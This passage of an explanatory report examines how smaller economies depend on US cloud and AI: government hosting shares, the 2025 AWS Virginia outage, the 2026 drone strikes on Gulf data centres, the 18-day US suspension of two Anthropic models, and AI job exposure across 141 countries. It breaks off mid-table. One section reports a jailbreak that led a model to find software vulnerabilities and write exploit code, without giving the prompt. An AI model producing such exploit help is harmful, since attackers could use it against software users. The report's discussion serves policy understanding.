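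The model makes its clearest prediction about small rich countries, and Bahrain and Singapore fit it. Its predictions for large rich countries are less definite. Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi write that these countries can either build up domestic suppliers, as South Korea has, or accept dependence, as the United Kingdom has. Both 1% and 51% are compatible with the model, so neither figure is a strong test of it.

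South Korea's low share also goes back some years. Kilpi cites a 2020 study by Singanamalla and colleagues, who found that only about 0.2% of South Korean government websites used any cloud or content delivery network. At that time the government mostly used conventional servers instead of US cloud, so a domestic cloud industry can hardly have been the original reason for the low share.

The freedom-of-information answers give some support to the labour part of the model. Running your own servers takes staff, so the model predicts more self-hosting where wages are low. In the Philippines, a low-wage country, government bodies hosted 32 of 52 services (62%) themselves, compared with 6% in Finland and none in the United Kingdom. But Kilpi also suggests other reasons for the difference, including that governments with bigger budgets may have been able to move to the cloud sooner.

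Country size explains Austria's cloud use less well. *Heads in the Clouds*, a 2021 study, found that 41% of the Austrian universities in its sample used a major cloud provider, compared with 51% in Germany and 34% in France. If size were decisive among rich countries, Austria, the smallest of the three, should have had clearly the highest share. The figures are five years old and cover universities rather than ministries, but they suggest that national habits or rules can outweigh size.

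Governments also write rules that keep foreign companies out. The US government's 2026 report on trade barriers lists five countries, including Canada, that restrict which cloud companies can win public contracts (Geist, 2026). Where such rules exist, a low US share may result from a political decision to pay more, which a comparison of costs would not predict. Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi say only that their data are "consistent with" the model.

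### Hosting and the use of AI

The 158-country study measures where governments host their websites, which does not show whether they depend on AI. A government can host every website on Amazon's cloud without using any AI. One that keeps all its websites on its own servers would score zero, even if its staff send documents to an American AI model every day and a failure of that model would disrupt their work.

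Researchers measure access to AI computing separately from government reliance on US cloud. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, counts the places where major cloud companies have installed hardware suited to AI. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL)*, the group behind both studies has found that powerful AI chips are concentrated in the United States and China, and calls the many countries without them "Compute Deserts". A country without such chips can still host its government websites on US cloud.

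The hosting figures still matter for AI because many AI services run in the same companies' data centres. A ministry that already keeps its records with Microsoft will probably find it easiest to buy AI from Microsoft too. That would increase its reliance on Microsoft without changing the share of its services hosted on US cloud.

### Vital services and invisible ones

Kilpi's thesis counts every service equally, so a national portal such as gov.uk has the same weight as a small agency's website. Suppose a government has 100 services and hosts three on US cloud, but those three pay pensions, issue prescriptions and let citizens log in to everything else. Its share is 3%, but an outage would stop much of its work. Another government might have 80 information pages on US cloud and lose little if they went offline for a day.

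Public records also omit systems that only officials use, such as those for managing benefit cases, because these run on closed networks. Defence and security bodies were the most likely to refuse Kilpi's requests, so some of the most sensitive services have the least confirmed data. More than three-quarters of European countries use American cloud for vital national security functions, according to a report covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *US cloud dominance a risk to European security*. Italy's 26%, for example, may therefore be a poor measure of how much its most important systems depend on US companies.

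Governments often lack this information. Dutch ministries reported 1,588 cloud services to the national court of audit but could not say what type of cloud 26% of them were (*Het Rijk in de cloud*, Algemene Rekenkamer, 2025). Two-thirds of the most important services lacked the required risk assessment. Such gaps would make it hard for a government to decide which services need a backup.

### What a low share can mean

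A government's US cloud share can be zero because the country has a strong domestic supplier or because it has hardly any online services. In the second case, people renew their licences at a counter, so a cloud failure abroad does not stop them. The country's direct exposure is low, but its public services are slower, and it can still be harmed if the failure disrupts its trading partners.

That protection may also weaken as the country grows richer. In the invented example, manual work costs the small poor country $20 per person. If its hourly wage rises from $5 to $15, manual work costs $60 and foreign cloud becomes the cheapest option. The country then joins the dependent group, even though its size and foreign policy have not changed.

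A government that avoids US cloud may still host its services abroad. A 2024 study of 61 countries by Kumar and colleagues, which Kilpi cites, found that governments in sub-Saharan Africa served about 52% of their web addresses from within their own borders, compared with about 98% in North America. Morocco hosts about a third of its government web addresses in France, and New Zealand hosts about 40% in Australia, according to the Internet Society's *Who Hosts the Government?*. The same analysis found that the American delivery network Cloudflare serves 49 governments. Kilpi's category of big US clouds excludes Cloudflare, so it misses any dependence on that company.

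### Sharing the fixed cost

Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi infer from their model that small rich countries could reduce their dependence by pooling demand. In the invented example, four countries of 5 million people each could share the $1 billion fixed cost and pay $50 per person, the same as for foreign cloud. With a fifth member, the cost falls to $40 per person, and a jointly owned cloud becomes the cheapest option for all five.

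A joint cloud would require five governments to agree on one system, where to put it and whose law applies to the data. The members would gain control over who can cut them off, but they would all depend on the same system and would still need a backup in case it fails. The location of the data centres would also matter, since strikes can disrupt cloud services, as happened in Bahrain in 2026.

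## Cloud failures in Virginia and the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, suffered two major failures within five months. In October 2025 a software fault in northern Virginia disrupted companies in dozens of countries for most of a day. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, and some customers lost data permanently. AI did not cause either failure, but many AI services run in the same data centres and rely on the same software.

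### Regions and availability zones

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company serves customers. AWS splits each region into at least three availability zones, which are separate sites that can each take over if another fails. The zones are far enough apart that a flood or fire is unlikely to hit two of them, but within 100 km of each other, according to Briefly's *War in Iran Damages Multiple AWS Data Centers, Challenging Multi-AZ Assumptions*.

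The short distance between zones makes copying fast. A signal takes about 1 millisecond to travel 100 km through optical fibre and back, but at least 50 milliseconds to travel between Dubai and Frankfurt, about 5,000 km apart, and back. Suppose a payment involves 20 steps, and each step has to wait for a second site to confirm its copy. The waiting adds 20 milliseconds within one region, but at least a second between Dubai and Frankfurt. Many companies therefore spread a system across zones but not across regions. Customers have to arrange more distant backups themselves (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

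Zones protect well against ordinary faults. In Tokyo, on the night of November 11–12, 2026, new virtual machines (rented computers that share a physical server) failed to start for several hours, mostly in one zone. AWS (2026) told customers on its status page that they could start machines in the other two zones, and machines already running kept working.

### How the Virginia region failed

The Virginia fault began at 2:48 am local time on October 20, 2025. It cut off DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB's numerical address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, and its entry there had become empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

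AWS changes these addresses constantly as it adds machines and removes broken ones. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate zones and enter the latest list in the directory. AWS uses three so that updates continue if one breaks down. On October 19, two of them interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A confirmed that its list was newer than the one in use, but then took unusually long to enter it.
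2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and Enactor B entered the latest one.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new list with its old one. It did not repeat its check.
4. Enactor B, which was deleting outdated lists, deleted the old list that Enactor A had just entered.

DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address. The deletion also left the system unable to accept further updates, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. Both Enactors had followed their instructions. The extra copies protected AWS against one Enactor breaking down, but not against a mistake in the instructions all three shared.

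### Why recovery took so long

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am Pacific time. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40 am, less than three hours after the outage began. But the whole region did not recover until 2:20 pm, so about four-fifths of the 14.5-hour outage came after engineers fixed the original fault.

The delay began with the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It needs the DynamoDB database to check in with each server every few minutes, and AWS starts new virtual machines only on servers with a current check-in. The check-ins lapsed while DynamoDB was down. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once, and the queue was so long that renewals timed out and went back into it. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am engineers began to limit incoming work and restart parts of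 the system, and by 5:28 am it had checked in with every server.

New machines then started without working network connections, because the system that sends out network settings had a backlog until 10:36 am. Automatic health checks tested these machines before the settings had arrived, recorded them as broken and took working equipment out of service. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 am. Some customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited longest. AWS restored the last of their systems 28 hours after the outage began.

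Virtual machines already running in Virginia kept running throughout the outage, so a company that had enough of them and did not use DynamoDB may have noticed little. A company that starts extra machines each morning as its customers arrive would have struggled well into the day.

### Effects outside the United States

In the United Kingdom, the outage disrupted services at the tax authority, HMRC, and at Lloyds Bank. It also crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Briefly's *AWS Disruption Exposes Fragility in Critical Cloud Infrastructure* reports that the outage affected thousands of companies in more than 60 countries. Only about 30 countries have more than 50 million people, so at least half of the affected countries must be smaller than that. The number of countries shows how far the outage spread but is a poor measure of how much any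 one smaller economy lost, since a country with a single company offline for ten minutes counts as much as the United Kingdom.

The time of day affected who lost most. DynamoDB was unreachable from 2:48 to 5:40 am Virginia time, when few people there were at work. That was 7:48 to 10:40 am in London and 2:48 to 5:40 pm in Singapore.

Some foreign customers' systems failed because they had chosen to run them in Virginia. Others ran their systems elsewhere but depended on Virginia in ways they may not have known about. Some could not log in to AWS's control panel in other regions. Redshift customers in every region who used AWS's identity service could not run queries for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Virginia.

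Customers also had trouble contacting support. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate customers because a system that supplies account details was returning wrong data. AWS had prepared for that system failing to respond, but not for it returning wrong data.

A customer can also depend on Virginia through its suppliers. A bank in Dublin might run its systems in Ireland but check its customers' identities through a company that uses servers in Virginia. AWS names no customers in its summary, so it is unclear which of these dependencies exposed HMRC and Lloyds to the outage.

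Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could go on using them, although changes took a long time to pass between those copies and Virginia. The copies limited the damage to these customers, but only AWS could have prevented the failure, because nobody outside the company could have found the flaw in the Enactors. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

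### The strikes in the UAE and Bahrain

Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that in early March 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American military bases, in retaliation for a joint US-Israeli campaign against it. According to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility for the strikes on AWS data centers and cited Amazon's support for the US military.

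At about 4:30 pm local time on March 1, objects struck a data centre in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the building's power. AWS's file storage service, S3, still operated normally, and customers who followed the usual backup plan of running their applications across several zones could carry on. About 17 hours later, a second zone lost power. S3 began to fail, and nobody could start new virtual machines anywhere in the region.

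AWS had designed S3 to withstand the loss of one zone, not two. Computing capacity has a similar limit. If three zones each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can take over its work by running at 90%. If two fail, the last one would have to run at 180%. To survive the loss of two zones, AWS or its customers would have to pay for three zones that are normally two-thirds idle.

AWS revised its forecast and its advice for the UAE several times:

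| When | Expected recovery | Main advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours after the first strike | Several hours | Use the other UAE zones |
| 18 hours after, with two zones down | Several hours | Move to another region |
| 26 hours after | At least a day | Restore from distant backups, ideally in Europe |
| April 30 | Several months | Move everything still accessible out of the region |
| September 15 | Never, for data held only in the zone hit first | Ask AWS for help with moving, if still needed |

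AWS's log shows that the two zones failed 17 hours apart, although Christian describes the strikes as simultaneous. Customers could still have moved their systems during that gap. In the first hours, AWS told them to use the neighbouring zones. It attributed the damage to drones only in an update that The Stack timed at nearly 36 hours after the first notice. Moving to the next zone would have been sensible in an ordinary power cut, but in an air war it put customers' systems in another building that drones could reach.

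Bahrain's region failed more slowly. AWS reported the first problems there at 05:56 UTC on March 2, three minutes before its first notice about the second UAE failure, according to the copy of its messages in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). A drone had landed near one of the sites. AWS advised customers to copy their data out of Bahrain, and most did. In April, the region lost a second zone and went offline. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log by an American database company that runs its cloud service on AWS, records that by April 1, about a month after the first problems, customers could no longer move or restore their Bahrain databases.

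On September 15 AWS announced that it could not recover any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a statement reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*. It has not disclosed how many customers permanently lost data or how much they lost, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. In mid-November, more than eight months after the strikes, both regions were still out of order, and AWS had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

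### Banks, payments and taxis

Christian reports significant outages at three large banks in the UAE (Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank) and at the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, an app that millions of residents use for taxis and food deliveries, also went down. Christian does not say how long each outage lasted. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank confirmed that its digital platform and mobile app were unavailable and blamed a regional IT disruption, without naming AWS.

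According to MongoDB's log, customers who ran their databases only in the UAE could find them completely unavailable, while those who also ran them in other regions might see little or no effect. Less is known about the effect on public services in Bahrain, where the government relied on US cloud providers for an estimated 81% of its digital services.

### Wide and short, or narrow and long

The Virginia fault began in the United States, the cloud provider's home country, and affected dozens of other countries for part of a day. The Gulf strikes did most of their damage in two smaller countries, the UAE and Bahrain, for months, while AWS's American regions kept running. The war was between other states, but the UAE and Bahrain hosted American bases and data centres. Hosting the data centres gave the two governments legal authority over the buildings, but it also meant that the damage occurred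 within their borders.

Amazon lost buildings and equipment, but AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a record pace, according to Haranas. Bahrain lost its only AWS region. Amazon's loss may well be the largest in dollar terms, but Bahrain was probably hit much harder relative to its size.

### AI services in the same data centres

In November 2026, AWS's list of services out of order in the UAE still included Bedrock, which customers use to access AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own. An AI service stops when its data centre or the software around it stops, even if nothing is wrong with the model. A hospital that used an AI model only through AWS's UAE region would have lost it in March, along with its databases.

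These failures do not show how often AI will cause outages, or how much harm follows when a hospital or bank loses only its AI. The UAE's banks, for example, lost their apps whether or not the apps used AI.

In one respect, customers can move AI services more easily than databases. A model is the same in every region, so an application can send its requests to Frankfurt instead of the UAE without first restoring lost data. An answer often takes several seconds, so an extra 50 milliseconds of delay hardly matters.

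Computing capacity could be a bigger obstacle. Hours after the first UAE strike, AWS warned that demand in the remaining zones might force customers to wait longer or accept a different type of machine. AI models need specialised chips, which are harder to find at short notice. Justin Copie, who runs a company that resells and manages AWS services, told Haranas that capacity for running AI models is scarcer than people realise. Customers could therefore move their data out of a failed region and still lack the chips to run their models.

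### Local hosting or a backup abroad

A Bahraini company that ran everything in Virginia would have had a day of disruption in October 2025 and none in March 2026. If it had run everything in Bahrain instead, it would probably have had only minor trouble in October but would have lost all its data by April.

Hosting within the country is faster, keeps working if undersea cables break, and puts the building under the authority of local courts. It gives less legal protection when the host is an American company, because the US Cloud Act still applies. The arrangements below also differ in which failures they can survive.

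| Arrangement | One zone fails | The whole region fails | War damages sites across the Gulf | Legal if data must stay in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several zones in one home region | Keeps running | Stops | Stops, may lose data | Yes |
| Second cloud company at home | Keeps running | Can switch over | May lose both | Yes |
| Backup in a neighbouring country | Keeps running | Can recover | May lose both | No |
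| Backup on another continent | Keeps running | Can recover | Can recover | No |

A UAE company that kept its foreign backup in Bahrain would have met even the strictest requirement for a copy abroad and still lost that copy. A backup's distance from the conflict matters more than whether it is in another country.

Data-location laws can forbid the only arrangement in the table that reliably survives a regional war. Christian writes that many government agencies, banks and healthcare providers could not legally move their data to a working region and had to wait, but names no particular law or customer. AWS said that most customers in both countries had resumed work in other regions, which suggests that either strict rules bound only a minority or regulators made exceptions.

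Permission to copy data abroad has to come before an outage to be useful. After Bahrain's second zone failed, it would have been too late for anyone whose only copy was in Bahrain. A government could allow encrypted copies abroad in normal times and keep the keys at home. The foreign host could not read the data, and the copy would survive an attack at home. Running a hospital's or a bank's systems from that copy would require computers abroad to decrypt the data, so the law could limit this to declared emergencies.

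Foreign backups also cost money, and the amount depends on how much data the customer is willing to lose. A daily copy needs little more than storage space, but the customer can lose up to a day of records. A second system that runs constantly and takes over within minutes can nearly double the bill. A tax authority might accept losing a day's filings because people can submit them again, but a payment company can't rely on its customers to reconstruct a day's transfers.

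*AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These could protect machines from drones, but not from a software fault like the one in Virginia. A backup abroad with the same American company can help with both, unless the US government orders that company to cut the customer off.

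## The 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most capable AI models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, although they were working normally.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic released both on June 9. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It released Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners that use it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Fable had been available for three days when the order arrived.

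### What happened, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| June 26 | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos again, while Fable stays off |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the order |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

News reports disagree about the date of the letter. Noqta gives June 1, Verdict a Thursday and Why Times June 13. Bloomberg obtained a copy dated Friday, June 12, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company received it that day. The June 13 date may come from the time difference, since it was 6:21 am on June 13 in Seoul when the letter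 arrived.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for any "foreign person", wherever that person was. In US export law this term excludes permanent residents, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out when discussing Anthropic's own staff. Why Times reports that only US citizens could keep their access, but a German with a US green card could still have used Fable legally, unlike a German on a student visa in Boston. In practice, neither could use it because Anthropic had switched Fable off for both.

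### A licence requirement sent by letter

Governments usually control exports through published lists of goods and destinations. The Commerce Department can also privately notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. This "is-informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never before used one to bar every foreigner.

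Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

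It is doubtful whether using an AI model counts as an export. A user in Nairobi sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

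Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order. Foreign developers can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, so giving them access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay finds this argument weak, because the same regulations let foreigners in the United States have finished software even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Rozenshtein calls the authority "plausible" and sees a better argument in treating some of the answers themselves, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology, which they might be.

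Farrell and Newman noted that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to cut others out of the internet. The export control system allowed it to cut others off from an AI model within days of the product's release. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

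### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

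David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks argued that the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. His account could be compatible with that of a person familiar with Anthropic, who told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

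Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model could reproduce the attack code. Anthropic also warned that if a government applied this standard to every company, it would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks.

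Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But if the results are right, the order denied attackers very little, because they could get the same help from models that stayed on the market. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case that a government that fears a dangerous capability is spreading should stop access first and settle the technical questions later. That makes sense if the jailbreak might have been the first sign of a larger vulnerability. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, but did not describe one.

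In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. If they were right, customers in dozens of countries lost a service because of a dispute that did not involve them.

The two sides settled on an additional filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so Fable was slightly less useful when customers regained access on July 1 than it had been before the suspension.

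### Who lost access

| Who | Model lost | When access could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Fable users in all countries, including the United States | Fable 5 | July 1 |
| More than 100 approved US institutions | Mythos 5 | From June 26 |
| Mythos partners outside the United States | Mythos 5 | June 30 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both | Mythos from June 26, Fable from June 30 |

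A user's nationality affected the length of the suspension for Mythos but not for Fable. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that foreign governments and companies did not know on June 26 when they would get access. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

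### The gap to the next best model

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer who lost Fable could use Opus 4.8 instead. The loss was the difference in value between the two models, which is much smaller than the value of having AI at all.

Suppose a software company finishes 100 tasks a day without AI, 130 with Opus 4.8 and 140 with Fable. If it lost Fable but kept Opus 4.8, it would finish 10 fewer tasks a day, a 7% drop. If it lost all AI models, it would finish 40 fewer, a 29% drop. Over the 12 weekdays between the order and its withdrawal, losing Fable would mean 120 fewer tasks, compared with 480 if the company had lost every model.

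If the company also needs two days to redirect its software to Opus 4.8 and test it, it loses another 260 tasks, more than twice the loss from using the weaker model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check their contracts, data rules and industry regulations before changing models. A bank may therefore need longer than a software company, unless it has approved a second model in advance.

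These numbers are invented, and Anthropic does not compare Fable with Opus 4.8 overall in either of its statements. The gap also depends on the task. It was zero for the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, since Opus 4.8 also found them. It was probably widest for the institutions that used Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

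### Effects in smaller economies

The best-documented loss outside the United States involves Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers. Legion was building Fable into its products and employs developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it sued the US government on June 23, arguing that export rules do not cover access to a model in the cloud.

In South Korea, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the state internet security agency were among the organisations that lost access to Mythos about ten days after joining the partner programme, according to SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*. India is Anthropic's second-largest market. In *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally*, Outlook Business expected the suspension to affect companies there but gave no example of one that had been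 affected.

The evidence from Singapore is mostly about future access. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how the government would secure access against further US restrictions and, failing that, how far behind the frontier Singapore could accept being. The digital ministry described access to frontier models as "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026). This assessment of losing access is much like the calculation above.

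These accounts name organisations that lost access, but none gives a figure for lost work or money, and none mentions a poor country. One reason may be that Fable had been available for only three days before the suspension, so hardly any hospital or ministry could have come to depend on it.

### The limit on GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day some Americans regained access to Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI says it did this at the US government's request and told the government who the partners were. The company objected to making this the usual practice, which it said "keeps the best tools" from users who need them, including "global partners". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the general release for July 9, 13 days later.

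This measure was milder than the one against Anthropic because customers could still use everything they already had, including GPT-5.5. The limit also covered Terra, a version about as capable as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so for some customers the only effect was a delay in getting the lower price.

For a buyer abroad, though, the two measures overlapped. Between June 26 and June 30, a company in Singapore could not use Fable, and it could use GPT-5.6 only if it was one of OpenAI's chosen partners. Contracts with both companies would have protected it against a technical fault at one, but not against government restrictions on both, since both are subject to the same government.

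OpenAI agreed to a request, and no licence was involved. An executive order of June 2 had already set out a voluntary system in which developers can show a new model to the government up to 30 days before release and choose early users together with officials. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has other tools it can use if they do not take part.

### Proof of dependence or a brief exception

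Several governments took the suspension as proof that their access depends on decisions in Washington. Asianet Newsable quoted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". He called on countries to diversify. The European Union spoke of a need for "technological sovereignty". France cited the suspension when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, according to Tom's Hardware.

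The suspension can also be seen as less alarming. The order lasted 18 days, affected Americans as well, and ended once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The United States had its own reasons to end it quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have weakened confidence in the whole American AI industry, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Keohane and Nye would have expected something like this, since a country that cuts off its customers also hurts itself.

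The order did not apply to Americans, who lost access to Fable only because Anthropic could not check nationality. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks. If developers introduce them, a future order could leave American users unaffected, and fewer American companies would have a reason to complain or sue. The partial return of Mythos already favored US institutions, which regained access before foreign partners did.

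The calmer reading is right about this episode, which did little measurable damage. It is less reliable for predicting the effects of the next one, because smaller economies were protected this time partly because Americans shared the loss. A single case also provides little evidence of how often such orders will come.

### If a suspension lasted longer

A rough estimate of the cost is the product of three things: the share of a country's work that relies on the suspended models, how much worse that work goes with the next best alternative, and the length of the suspension. A hypothetical country with a yearly output of $500 billion can serve as an example.

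| | Share of work affected | Loss on that work | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short suspension, light use | 2% | 7% | 18 days | about $35 million |
| Long suspension, heavy use | 30% | 20% | 1 year | $30 billion |

The second loss is 6% of a year's output, as much as is lost in a severe recession. It is nearly 900 times the first. The longer duration accounts for a factor of only about 20, and heavier use and a worse alternative account for the rest.

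Whether the gap closes or grows depends on which models the order covers. If an order covering only Anthropic's two models had stayed in force, customers could have moved to GPT-5.6 after four weeks, and the gap might have closed. Under an order covering all the leading American models, foreign users would fall further behind with each new release and would have to rely on Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7 or on older open-weight ones. The cost would then depend largely on the "frontier premium", which is how much worse these alternatives are in ordinary work.

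Customers can also lose the ability to work without AI. SUTD's *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* says a sudden loss of access could do serious harm in banks, healthcare and public services. A hospital that still employs the clerks who used to schedule its operations can go back to their methods for a few weeks. Once those clerks have left, it needs another AI model that it has already tested on its own schedules, from a supplier that the same order does not cover.

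## Jobs and remittances in 141 countries

Companies that rely on AI are harmed when it fails, but their workers and suppliers can lose income even when it works well. Some of those workers and suppliers are in countries that use very little AI. If an American bank starts using a chatbot for customer service, a call centre in Jamaica may lose its contract. If AI leads Russian employers to hire fewer people, families in Tajikistan may receive less money from relatives working in Russia.

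In July 2026, Murugan, Aguirre, Nagaraj and Bommasani published estimates of how much AI could affect work in 141 countries. For countries that rely heavily on money sent home by migrants, they also estimated how much AI could affect work where the money comes from.

### How the score is calculated

The national score is an average of scores for occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

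national exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of workers × exposure score)

An invented country with three occupations shows how this works.

| Occupation | Share of workers | Exposure score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm workers | 50% | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Shop workers | 30% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Office clerks | 20% | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Whole country | 100% | | 0.245 |

The clerks are a fifth of the workforce but account for about half of the national score. If another fifth of the workforce moved from farms to offices, the score would rise to 0.345, even if AI did not change.

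The occupational scores come from a 2025 index by Gmyrek and colleagues at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The index rates 3,265 tasks in 427 occupations from 0 to 1 by how much working time AI could save. Murugan and colleagues averaged these scores into 40 broad occupational groups to match the ILO's employment figures. Some groups combine very different jobs, such as lawyers and musicians.

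Saving workers time does not always lead to job losses. A clerk who can write a letter in half the time may write twice as many, take on other work or be dismissed, and the exposure score is the same in all three cases. Job losses in the United States have been small so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites Dallas Federal Reserve research that found total employment grew by about 2.5% after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while employment in the most exposed tenth of industries fell by 1%.

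### Why office work explains most of the difference

Luxembourg and Singapore have the highest scores, at about 0.37, and Burundi has the lowest, at 0.14. The United States scores 0.32 and India 0.22. On average, countries in Europe and Central Asia score 50% higher than those in Sub-Saharan Africa.

The share of workers who are managers, professionals, technicians or clerks accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between countries. This is not very surprising, because office jobs have high scores and each occupation has the same score everywhere, so national scores can differ only because countries have different mixes of jobs. Burundi scores low because most of its people work in farming and other manual jobs.

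Women are more exposed than men in 91% of countries, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. The exceptions are countries where most employed women still work on farms or in household businesses.

Murugan and colleagues also tried two other sets of occupational scores, and the ranking of countries barely changed. But those sets also give each occupation the same score in every country, so the similar rankings do not test that assumption.

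### Checks against actual use of AI

If the scores are meaningful, people in high-scoring countries should use AI more. Murugan and colleagues tested this with data from three companies:

- **Anthropic:** a country that scores 0.10 higher has about 12 times as much use of the AI model Claude per working-age person.
- **OpenAI:** the company publishes only a ranking of countries by ChatGPT use. The most exposed fifth of countries rank near the top, on average above 86% of the others, and the least exposed fifth rank near the bottom.
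- **Microsoft:** a score 0.10 higher goes with about 200 more AI users per 1,000 people of working age.

The scores do well in these tests, but so does national income. The table shows what share of the variation in AI use between countries each set of facts explains.

| Facts used to predict AI use | Claude (114 countries) | ChatGPT (88) | Microsoft data (106) |
|---|---|---|---|
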